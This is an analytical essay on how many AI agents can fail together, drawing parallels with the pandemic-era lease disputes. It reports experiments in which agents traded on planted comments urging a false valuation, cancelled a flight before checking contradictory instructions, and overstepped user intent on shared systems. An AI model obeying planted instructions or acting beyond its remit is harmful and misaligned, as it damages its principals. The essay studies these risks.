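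England had no comparable way to settle rent claims in bulk, and McKendrick notes in *Covid, contracts and change of circumstances* that the pandemic did not lead its judges to reconsider frustration. Government guidance and temporary legislation dealt with problems that other legal systems would handle under their standard contract rules. This was slow, but legislatures have an advantage over courts in a common shock. A court can only divide the loss between landlord and tenant, whereas a government can pay part of it out of taxes and borrowing, and so spread it over people outside the contract and over years when the shops are open again.

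## How one event can upset many AI agents at once (2025–2026)

England's cinemas closed together in March 2020 because one set of regulations covered them all. A single outside event can stop many AI agents in the same way, but agents can also go wrong together for other reasons. Thousands may run on the same AI model and make the same mistakes, rely on the same false report, or depend on the same data centre. They may also react to one another, so that one agent's error prompts another to act.

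Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that instructs it. A principal that tests its agent before using it learns how often the agent fails, but not whether it will fail at the same moment as other principals' agents.

### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose each of N agents fails on a given day with probability p, and the failures of any two agents have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that one agent's failure is no guide to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always fail together. The share of agents that fail averages p whatever r is. How far the share swings around that average depends on its variance:

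**Variance of the failed share = p(1 − p) × [r + (1 − r)/N]**

The failed share is the sum of N yes-or-no outcomes divided by N. Each outcome has variance p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents adds a covariance of r × p(1 − p). Adding these up and dividing by N² gives the formula.

The term (1 − r)/N shrinks as the group grows, because independent failures average out. But r does not depend on N, so when r is above zero, adding agents eventually stops helping. The table gives the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) when each agent fails 2% of the time.

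| Number of agents | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4% | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.4% | 7.7% |

With 1,000 independent agents, about 20 fail on an average day, and more than 40 almost never fail on the same day. If the correlation r is 0.3, the average is still 20, but the standard deviation is about 77. Because the number of failures cannot fall below zero, a standard deviation that large means many quiet days and a few very bad ones. For example, the agents might fail independently on 70% of days and all fail or all succeed together on the other 30%. That gives a correlation of exactly 0.3, and all 1,000 agents fail together on 0.6% of days, or about twice a year. Other patterns fit the same correlation, so r alone does not determine how bad the worst day will be.

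A principal with one agent has the same 2% risk in every column of the table. Correlation matters to businesses that must handle all the failures at once, such as a hotel, a payment processor or an insurer, which cannot spread a common shock among their customers.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply this idea to a fleet of agents that all run on one model. Both work for the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, and prove that a fault in the shared model sets a minimum risk that adding agents cannot reduce. Their parameters are illustrative, so the result doesn't establish how likely such a fault is. They also conclude that only prevention, not monitoring, can remove this minimum. For irreversible harm, this conclusion assumes that no reviewer can step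 in before the agent acts. That assumption fits a trade that settles in milliseconds much better than a purchase that a manager can hold for an hour.

### Agents that run on the same model

As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan warned in 2021 that a scoring system can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave society worse off if they all adopt it, because they then make the same mistakes about the same people. Less accurate judges who make their mistakes independently can do better as a group.

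*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how similar agents' mistakes are by marking their answers to 50 questions right or wrong and comparing the marks. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different models. The reciprocal of the bracketed term in the variance formula gives the equivalent number of independent forecasters. Ten agents on one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten on different models to about 2.2. By the same arithmetic, a million agents on one model would be equivalent to only about 1.5.

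In another test, ten agents on the same model traded in a prediction market, which was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. The margin of error on the market's figure was 5.2 points, so the market may not have been less accurate, but the other nine agents brought no detectable improvement.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions and found higher correlations between their errors, of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures are less informative than they look because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so any two models being compared subtract the same number. If half the events happened, two forecasters who independently picked probabilities at random would show a correlation of 0.75. The study also acknowledges that some of the models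 may have seen the answers in their training data. The prediction-market figures are better evidence because they are based on marking answers right or wrong, which avoids the problem with the shared outcome.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models, which found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, two random guessers who are both wrong would agree a third of the time, so the tendency to make the same mistakes is real but smaller than 60% suggests.

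Some of this similarity comes from the questions, since people also tend to fail on the hard ones. Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with AI, in which five coding agents running on 23 models wrote 48 versions in three programming languages. Many of these also failed on the same inputs, and changing the model, the agent and the language did not make the mistakes independent.

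In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether more capable models also behave more alike. They asked seven models how they would trade in 64 market scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the price gap, since such trades push the price towards the true value. The remaining part was more similar between two capable models than between two weak ones. Averaging over any number of these models would leave a variance of at least 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model.

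The test is suggestive but small. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. Most of the models were small, cheap versions.

Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of two models coming from the same company, and concluded that buying from more companies does not address the main cause of correlated failure. But only three of the 21 pairs shared a company, so the data can hardly support that conclusion. The prediction-market figures suggest otherwise, since a correlation of 0.40 is much lower than 0.68.

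There is less evidence on whether different roles or prompts help. In the prediction-market study, some agents were told to bet against the truth, and the correlation between their errors and those of the honest agents was −0.33. This shows that a prompt can keep agents on the same model from making the same errors, but it did so by making some of them wrong on purpose, which isn't practical for a business.

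*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes 21 agents that each build an investment portfolio by a different method. If they all run on the same model, the apparent variety may be "a single hidden bet". But each agent uses ordinary software for the calculation, so different methods produce different portfolios even if the agents share a model. The danger of sharing a model is therefore greatest when the agents judge one another's work. The paper proposes testing for this by running the system again with a mixture of models, but gives no results.

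Agents can vary without being less accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* also cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Developers who train on similar text in similar ways may not produce such varied models.

### Agents that read the same information

Ross and colleagues also put models into a simulated market to test what happens when every agent reads the same thing. The asset's true value began at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. The agents saw a rough estimate of this value and traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. As agents replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the true value, so acting alike was useful as long as the agents had good information.

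The researchers then showed every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When only AI agents were trading, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than with random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this experiment, did worst, with only 42% of its orders pushing the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for a Gemini model. When the comments were mixed and inconsistent, all of the three models' orders had pushed the price in the right direction.

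The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured whether they would obey planted instructions. Agents that only read a mistaken news report might do better. Each run used a single model, and each setting had only three runs.

Ross and colleagues did not try a mixture of models, but their mathematics partly shows whether one would have helped. They divide an agent's errors into a part that comes from its model, a part that comes from information everyone shares, and a part peculiar to that agent. If these make up 30%, 20% and 50% of the variance, the errors of two agents on the same model have a correlation of 0.5, and those of two agents on different models have a correlation of 0.2. Mixing models removes the correlation due to the model but not the correlation due to shared information, which grows when false comments reach every agent.

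In a simulation in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026), the chance that two trading agents lose money in the same period rises from 39.2% in calm conditions to 79.3% under stress. These figures are not findings, because Aldridge and Krawciw chose the settings to produce them. They also set each agent's own chance of a loss at 60% in calm conditions and 85% under stress. Two independent agents would then lose together 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) in calm conditions and 72% (0.85 × 0.85) under stress, so correlation adds about 3 and 7 points respectively. Nearly all of the increase comes from the assumption that each agent does worse under stress.

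The simulation still illustrates how r can change. Aldridge and Krawciw assume that the agents respond more strongly to a shared signal in a crisis, which raises the correlation between their returns from 0.21 to 0.81. If real agents behave like this, a principal who measures r in ordinary weeks will underestimate it for a crisis.

If banks pool their data on suspected fraud, one wrong entry could lead many banks' agents to refuse the same honest customers at the same time, even if each bank had built its own agent.

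### Agents that react to one another

Losses can also spread between agents whose only connection is a shared market. Aldridge and Krawciw describe how, in August 2007, one or more large investment funds that traded by computer model had to sell shares quickly. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, which lost money despite having no formal connection to the sellers. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market. Both events happened long before language models could trade, and the software involved followed fixed rules.

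Agents can also spread mistakes by talking to each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes systems in which several agents discuss a task and then vote. Agents tend to move towards what looks like the majority view even if it is wrong, and each one that moves makes the majority look stronger. The principal then mistakes a unanimous vote for strong evidence.

Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of failing by itself, and this chance rises by half a percentage point for each 1% of its peers that fail. The share that fails, x, is then 2% + 0.5x, which gives x = 4%. If the chance rises by 0.8 points instead, the share is 10%. Nagaraj and Lee call this effect a social multiplier, and in their model it increases both the average loss and the part of the risk that does not shrink as the fleet grows. If agents copy each other more under stress, their failures become correlated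 even without an outside event.

Nagaraj and Lee also model failures that pass along the links between agents. If each failure causes more than one further failure on average, a single fault can spread through the fleet like an epidemic. Dividing the fleet into separate groups makes this less likely. But cutting the technical links may not be enough, because a compromised agent can also mislead its peers by giving them a plausible reason to act. Nagaraj and Lee say their model still has to be fitted to real data, so the size of these effects has not yet been measured.

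### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

The clearest real case of many agents losing the same model began on 12 June 2026. Three days earlier, the AI company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of cyber defence partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US export control order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using either model.

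American users lost access too, although the order did not mention them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Anthropic's other models kept working, and customers moved to them. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its coding assistant, Copilot, on 12 June and left the older Claude models in place. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* describes how Cosmic, a software company whose customers run agents on its platform, redirected every agent that used Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It reports no downtime. This is the company's own account, but GitHub's notice also shows that substitutes were available that day.

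Switching was harder for some people who had to do it themselves. Kondratiuk (2026), in *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*, describes running an important workflow on a backup model the next day. He had to restructure his prompt, and the backup model used a different format for calling tools. One step also did nothing and raised no alarm. This is one developer's experience, but it shows that replacing a lost tool can cause failures that are harder to notice than the loss itself.

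The withdrawal probably did little harm overall. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that the model was so new that most large companies had not yet built anything important on it. A similar order against a model that businesses had used for a year would be much more disruptive. The effect would also depend on whether the order left an alternative available. The 2020 closures left none for cinemas that might otherwise have sublet. Cosmic's customers were better off because the order covered only two models, but they all moved to the same substitute and so still depended on one model.

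Anthropic also added a filter to Fable 5 before bringing it back, to block the technique that had worried the government. It admits that the filter stops more harmless requests in routine coding. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. An agent whose principal set it up to use Fable 5 may therefore do part of its work on Opus 4.8.

A short fault on 16 July shows how an average can hide a cluster of failures. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) puts the average error rate for Copilot requests to Fable 5 at 1.4% over about four and a half hours, with a peak of 30.85%. The fault was at the model's provider. Copilot's other models had no significant trouble, so users could avoid the fault by switching to one of them. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) describes errors on several Claude models that same day, with most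 of the errors in the first hour. Switching to another model from the same company therefore gives some protection, but the customer still depends on that company's systems.

### Amazon's outage in October 2025

Agents also depend on ordinary computing services. Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, a fault in northern Virginia hit DynamoDB, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS repaired the fault by 2:25 the next morning, but customers could not start new virtual servers normally until 1:50 that afternoon, 14 hours after the fault began.

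Repeated attempts explain part of the difference, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. An internal AWS system manages the physical machines that run customers' servers, and has to check in with each machine every few minutes to keep control of it. During the fault the checks failed, and the system gradually lost control of its machines. When the database returned, the system tried to regain them all, but there were so many that attempts expired before it could finish them, and each expired attempt added another to the queue. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse".

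For example, suppose a system handles 100 requests a minute in order of arrival, a request is useless after ten minutes, and 5,000 arrive together. The system handles 1,000 in time. The other 4,000 expire, and their senders send 4,000 replacements, which join the end of the queue. If the system works through the expired requests first, that takes another 40 minutes, and by then the replacements have expired too. After the first ten minutes, the system is still running at full capacity but handles no requests in time.

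AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 its engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the system, which cleared the queues, and by 5:28 it had regained every machine. A second system then took until 10:36 to deliver the backlog of network settings for new servers. The limits helped recovery but caused customers' requests for new servers to keep failing for hours.

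Simultaneous retries by AWS's own systems therefore slowed the recovery. AWS does not blame its customers' retries, and nothing in its account suggests that AI agents made matters worse. But agents that all retry as soon as a service returns could create the same kind of queue, because the mechanism does not depend on what kind of software is retrying.

### Losing the tool and losing the assumption

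The withdrawal of Fable 5 took away a tool. A principal who had told an agent to review some code still wanted the review, and another model could do it. In a mass premise failure, the agents still work but their instructions no longer make sense. The burned music hall in *Taylor v Caldwell* is like the lost tool, and the cancelled procession in *Krell v Henry* is like the failed premise.

The same event can undermine the assumption behind an instruction or leave an agent unable to carry it out, depending on the instruction. An agent told to buy a year's use of Fable 5 for a project due on 20 June could still make the payment, but the assumption behind the purchase had failed. An agent that ran on Fable 5 had no model to carry out its instruction, even though the instruction was still sound. The wording of Germany's closure orders had separated shops from hotels in much the same way.

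A false assumption often produces no error message, whereas a lost tool usually does. The AWS outage involved conventional software, but it contains good examples of false assumptions, including the one that started it. AWS runs several copies of a program that updates the address records for DynamoDB, so that if one fails the others can continue. Before writing a new set of addresses, each copy checks once that its version is newer than the one in use. On 19 October one copy passed this check and then ran very slowly. By the time it wrote its addresses, another copy had installed newer ones, so the result of the check was no longer true. The slow copy replaced the newer addresses with its old set, a clean-up routine deleted that set as out of date, and DynamoDB was left with no address.

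Later that morning, automatic health checks made things worse. AWS removes machines that fail these checks from service, on the assumption that they are faulty. New machines whose network settings had not yet arrived were failing although nothing was wrong with them, so the automation removed working capacity that customers needed. Engineers switched off that part of the automation at 9:36. The software at AWS's support centre was designed to bypass an account system that failed to respond. The account system responded with invalid answers instead, so the bypass did not start and legitimate customers could not reach their support cases.

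Using different models helps much less against a false assumption than against a lost tool. Suppose 1,000 companies tell their agents to book hotel rooms for a trade fair, and the organiser cancels the fair that morning. Every agent can book its rooms correctly, and the rooms will still be useless. This doesn't require a fault in a shared model, because the companies all assumed the fair would take place. The choice of model only affects whether an agent notices the cancellation before it books.

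If each agent has a 70% chance of noticing, about 300 go ahead on average, however alike the agents are. If they notice or miss it independently, the number will usually be within about 30 of that. Researchers measured an error correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model. That correlation would raise the standard deviation from about 14 agents to about 380, so nearly all the companies might cancel their plans in time on one day, and most of them might book on another. With the 0.40 measured between different models, the standard deviation would still be about 290. These figures could be too high or too low, because nobody has measured whether agents overlook a changed assumption together as often as they get the same forecast wrong. They also assume that every agent has the same chance of noticing. If the organiser announces the cancellation only by email to ticket holders, agents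 without access to that email will all miss it, whichever model they use.

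## What the lease disputes suggest for instructions given to many AI agents

An agent told only to book hotel rooms for a trade fair has to decide what to do about the rooms when it notices that the fair has been cancelled. Lawyers and economists call a contract with this kind of gap incomplete. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that the goals people set for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. Nobody can think of every event in advance, and spelling out even the likely ones takes time and money.

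Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward does not depend on vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk round the vase. Law and custom add implied terms to human contracts, and a worker who broke the vase could expect to pay for it or lose the job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need a similar outside source of norms, since no designer can write in every rule.

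*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes testing whether AI systems use legal methods to interpret ambiguous rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI developers have neglected the tools lawyers use to keep interpretation consistent, so different models may apply the same rules differently.

The robot in the 2018 paper works alone, whereas in the lease disputes one event exposed the same gap in thousands of agreements. The five lessons below are inferences from those disputes, and the cited experiments test only parts of the reasoning behind them.

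### Does the instruction cover the fact?

In the Canary Wharf case, the judge asked whether the lease provided for a tenant that had to leave, whatever the reason, and did not look for a clause on Brexit. An agent can likewise ask whether its instructions provide for a given outcome, whatever the cause. Suppose a repair shop tells its agent to buy ten units of a spare part, and to buy another maker's equivalent if the part is unavailable. The shop may have been thinking of an ordinary shortage, but the instruction also covers a factory fire, a strike or an export ban. The agent only has to establish that it cannot get the part, which is much easier than finding out why.

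A fallback meant for an ordinary shortage may not work in a general one. If the factory closes, every other shop needs the equivalent too, and its maker soon runs out. The European Medicines Agency's right to sublet similarly lost much of its value once Canary Wharf had plenty of empty offices. An agent that checks whether its instruction covers the fact therefore learns what it may do, but not whether doing it will help.

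Often the instruction has no fallback, and the agent has to guess what its principal would have wanted. AI models do well on a version of this question, which Lord Radcliffe thought nobody could answer about the parties to a contract. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts, typically one that settled what would happen after a particular event, and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the contract. Lay people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and the models 88% of the time. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual.

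An agent could therefore serve most shops well by assuming they want what shops usually want. A shop with unusual needs would often get the wrong result, and switching to another company's agent might not help, because Arbel and Hoffman found that differently trained models kept giving the same answer. The contracts they studied also had a right answer, since the parties had thought about the event. In the Cine-UK appeal, the tenants lost partly because a landlord and tenant could have dealt with a pandemic in many reasonable ways. A shop that has never thought about a factory fire could also deal with one in many reasonable ways.

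### What literal performance protects

If every agent carries out its instruction exactly as written, the result is predictable. English and French courts enforced lockdown rent as the leases were written, and the tenants bore the whole loss. Similarly, if agents keep booking rooms for the cancelled fair, the hotels earn their full price and the principals bear the whole loss.

Some AI models may lean towards literal readings. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Saran (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. The same was true of students in the experiment, but professional judges were influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. Changing the prompts did not make the model decide more like a human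 judge. This is weak evidence about agents, because GPT-4o is now an old model and a criminal appeal is very different from a hotel booking.

The best argument for literal performance is that other people rely on it, as Canary Wharf relied on its tenant's commitment. But that argument depends on a promise, and a principal who instructs an agent has not yet promised the hotel anything. Until the agent places the order, the hotel has no right to the money, and the principal can change its mind for free. Once the agent has ordered, the principal is in much the same position as Cine-UK, and the contract with the hotel determines who bears the loss. The rent cases are therefore a good reason to honour orders that agents have already placed, but not to place more.

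### One finding for everyone

Germany's presumption spared tenants from proving that the closures had seriously changed the circumstances behind their leases, but left open how far the rent should fall. A seller or an online marketplace could do something similar for agents by publishing a single notice that the factory has closed and has 4,000 units left, so a thousand agents would not each have to find this out.

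There is good evidence that such a notice would help. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. They took successful attempts, identified an assumption behind each one, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and made it false while keeping the task possible. Across seven models, the average success rate on one set of 140 tasks fell from 84% to 53%. Telling the agents what had changed, but not what to do about it, recovered about 72% of the loss.

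Critics of the German presumption complained that it covered only what tenants could easily have proved. That complaint has some force for AI agents too, because an agent can notice a change and still not revise its approach. In Singh and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 78% of attempts and Grok in only 47%.

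Leaving the remedy open causes a further difficulty when there are many agents, because those that learn the same fact may all choose the same remedy. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to complete on either of two servers before a deadline. The larger server had failed and then recovered. With nine jobs and one round left, the larger server could take six jobs and the smaller one could take two. They showed all nine remaining agents a record proving that the larger server was working again.

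On four of the five models, all or nearly all agents then chose the larger server. It completed six jobs and rejected three, while the smaller server stood idle. An agent that expected the other eight to choose the larger server could have been certain of success on the smaller one. If each agent had chosen at random, with a 74% chance of picking the larger server, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

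The shared record raised the number of jobs completed by agents on GPT-6.1 Sol from about two to six, but made no clear difference on two other models. The agents still needed something to make them choose differently from one another. When Ezaki and colleagues gave every agent a different number, without explaining what it was for, groups on Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 5.12 when all the agents in a group had the same number. Agents on Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and all kept choosing the larger server, but an explicit rule that assigned agents to servers by number worked for them.

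Once a shared finding has removed the dispute about the facts, somebody still has to divide up what is left.

### Flat rules and individual review

German courts disagreed over whether to apply a flat rule, which is quick, or to look at each case, which is slower but fairer. Anyone dividing a scarce resource among AI agents faces the same choice.

Flat rules have the same weakness for agents as they had for tenants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a rule against breaking vases can be wrong if the agent is carrying boxes of medical equipment that injured patients urgently need. But the vase might be sacred to those patients, who might believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery. No designer can settle all such cases in advance.

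AI would remove only part of the work of individual review. Software can read a shop's accounts in seconds, but somebody still has to check that they are true and complete, and an agent representing the shop has an incentive to present its needs as strongly as it can. The Dutch Supreme Court's compromise looks more promising, with one formula for everyone and a judge who can depart from it in unusual cases.

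### Freezing the orders

Freezing agents' orders for an hour would give people more time, as the English moratorium on evictions did. It would help most before an irreversible step. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentAbstain* that agents running on seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

The postponed orders remain when the freeze ends, much as the rent debts remained after the moratorium. If all the agents resume at once, they create the rush that the freeze was meant to prevent, like the queue of retries that slowed Amazon's recovery. A freeze can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. The moratorium bound the landlords, who had the power to evict, but a freeze on a thousand agents would not bind other buyers, who could take the factory's last 4,000 units in the meantime. To prevent that,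 the seller would also have to hold back the stock.

Later deadlines may do more good than a pause. In one version of the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents two rounds instead of one to finish the last nine jobs. Agents still crowded onto the larger server, but this did no harm because the server completed the rejected jobs in the next round. A pause without a later deadline would instead use up a round in which agents could have tried again.

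### A thousand agents and 4,000 parts

Suppose 1,000 repair shops each tell an agent to buy ten units of the same spare part this morning. Overnight, a fire closed the factory, leaving 4,000 units in its warehouse to fill orders for 10,000. Another maker has 3,000 units of an equivalent part. The table assumes that sellers fill each order completely until they run out, except where there is a common cut. In the last row, 500 shops that ask for an exception each receive six of the equivalent parts in addition to four of the original.

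| What happens | Parts sold | Shops with all ten | Shops with four | Shops with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents carry on | 4,000 | 400 | 0 | 600 |
| All agents stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| All agents switch to the equivalent | 3,000 | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| Common cut to four each | 4,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Common cut, with the equivalent for exceptions | 7,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

If all the agents carry on, the 400 fastest get everything, regardless of need. If they all stop, 4,000 usable parts stay in the warehouse, which is worse unless somebody uses the pause to arrange a better division. If they all switch, the factory's 4,000 parts also go unsold, and fewer shops get parts than if they had all carried on. Having each agent choose a maker at random would be better than any of these. About 500 orders would reach each maker, both would sell out, and 700 shops would get all ten parts.

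Agents might well all switch to the same maker. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a market in which 50 AI agents booked lorries from 20 haulage firms. On the first day, up to 76% of the agents asked for the same firm. Mixing models from three AI companies made no clearly detectable difference. Showing the agents how much capacity each firm had left cut the concentration by a third and doubled the customers' overall gain.

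Cutting every shop's order to four parts is attractive if the first few parts matter most. Suppose each shop has four urgent repairs worth €100 each and six routine ones worth €40 each, so a full order is worth €640. If the agents carry on, 400 full orders are worth €256,000. With the same stock, the cut gives 1,000 shops parts worth €400 each, or €400,000 in total. But if every shop is repairing a machine that needs all ten parts, the cut is the worst choice, because the shops pay for 4,000 parts and still have no working machines.

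The reason to allow exceptions is that real shops would have different needs. Reviewing all 1,000 shops at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, more than four working weeks for one person. If only the 100 shops that need all ten parts ask for an exception, the review takes about 17 hours. Those 100 shops would also need 600 of the equivalent parts. If there were no equivalent, the other 900 shops would have to go down from four parts each to three.

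The time saved depends on how many shops ask, and an agent can ask with almost no effort. If all 1,000 ask, the review takes 167 hours again. A possible remedy, based on the German rule that a tenant must prove its own hardship, is to require each shop to send proof with its request, such as the repair order for the machine.

No agent could apply the cut alone. It would have to know there were 1,000 buyers, and any agent that still ordered ten would gain at the others' expense. In the server experiment, telling agents on two models how many others were competing did not stop them from crowding together. The seller or the marketplace therefore has to impose the cut. That is simple if the shops have not yet ordered. If the factory had already promised ten parts to each shop, it would face Wijsmuller's problem with the two barges, because each shop could argue that the factory itself had chosen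 to deliver less.

### Where agents differ from tenants

Courts could treat a lease as a division of risk because the landlord and tenant had agreed to it. A shop and its agent have made no such agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that designers and machines do not bargain over the machine's goals the way people bargain over a contract, and that the two are in principle on the same side. An agent also has no money of its own to lose. The English judges' reluctance to shift a loss from one party to the other therefore applies between the shop and its seller, not between the shop and its agent. The example also raises the question of how competing principals should share a scarce supply, which the courts did not have to answer in the rent cases.

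An agent can also ask what its instruction means before it acts, whereas judges read a lease after the parties are in dispute. If a thousand agents each ask their own shop owner a question that takes ten minutes to answer, the owners still spend the same 167 hours in total, but they finish in ten minutes. Each owner can say whether four parts would be any use, but not how many parts the other shops should get.

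Agents ask for clarification much less often than they should. *AM-Bench* (2026) reports that they rarely asked, even when users had left out important limits on what the agent could do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that agents tend to act on vague instructions and are hardly more careful when a mistake would affect more people. On shared systems, such as those that control software releases and network traffic, they went beyond what the user meant at rates of 60–77%. Agents did better when they had a specific tool for asking the user a question.

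Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act in one version, while a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. In tasks where the warning sign appeared only during the work, agents had already seen it in 74% of the cases where they failed to stop. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Whether a single agent should stop by default when its assumption fails is a separate question, which depends mainly on whether the next step is reversible.

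Agents also act much faster than courts. The German courts took almost two years to decide one shop's rent for April 2020, but an agent can place an order within seconds of the fire. By the time anyone has considered the shops' needs, the 400 fastest agents will have the parts. Any rule for sharing them therefore has to be set before the fire, when nobody knows which shops it will favour.

The most serious difference is that many agents may be copies of the same model. German courts disagreed about lockdown rent throughout 2021. This was unfair to tenants who happened to sue in the wrong city, but it let the Federal Court of Justice compare several answers before choosing one. A judge who misread the law affected the parties in their own cases, and those parties could appeal. If one model wrongly treats a part as equivalent, every shop whose agent runs on it may order a part that doesn't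 fit.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, list correlated behaviour by agents as a new risk to whole systems such as finance. They exaggerate the contrast with people by calling people's correlated behaviour "always intentional". Cine-UK, Gap and Action France all stopped paying rent in spring 2020 without needing to agree on it. But those companies had separate managers and lawyers, who later made different arguments.

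Two studies suggest that AI systems agree with one another more than human experts do, even when they are not copies of the same model. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI models and three people rated legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On one measure, how comprehensive the reasoning was, the models' agreement score was 0.41 and the people's was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement. But each model's ratings matched the average human rating only weakly.

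Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, asked 26 models to grade essays from Thailand's bar exam. Where the human examiners disagreed, 22 of the models gave marks close to the majority's, and none reproduced the minority's reading. The majority may have been right about those essays, but higher courts sometimes adopt the minority view.

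### Who could issue the finding

The factory knows about the fire and its remaining stock before anyone else, but it might exaggerate the shortage to raise its price. A marketplace that sells both makers' parts can see the orders as well as the stock, so it could also set the common cut if most buyers use it. An AI developer could notify every agent that runs on its model, but not the agents on other models, and it knows little about what the agents are buying. Reed and colleagues describe this split, in which developers know their models' weaknesses and users know what they are using the models for.

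A public authority would be the most neutral issuer but probably the slowest. Germany's presumption took effect more than nine months after Saxony closed its shops. It would be sensible for a public authority to set rules in advance about who may publish a finding and who pays if it is wrong, and for the marketplace to publish the facts under those rules. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar arrangement, in which parties deliberately leave a gap in a contract for a third party to fill when more information is available.

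Reed and colleagues write that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended stress tests for AI in finance by the end of 2026. These tests could include a false report, to show how many firms' agents would act on it.

A wrong finding is dangerous because everyone receives it. Suppose that 100 false rumours of factory closures reach the 1,000 agents over several years. If each agent judges every rumour separately and wrongly believes 5% of them, about 50 agents stop buying each time, for a total of about 5,000 mistaken stops. If a marketplace investigates instead and gets only one rumour wrong, there are 1,000 mistaken stops, but they all happen on the same day. A factory can survive losing 50 orders much more easily than losing all 1,000. Separate judgment would be less safe than this example suggests, though, because agents on the same model would often believe the same rumours.

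German landlords could try to disprove the presumption, and agents should likewise be able to try to disprove a finding. An agent that gets a confirmed delivery date from the factory should be free to order, and should report the date so that the marketplace can correct its notice. Some agents would have to keep checking for this to work, because nobody would find a mistake in the notice if every agent trusted it.

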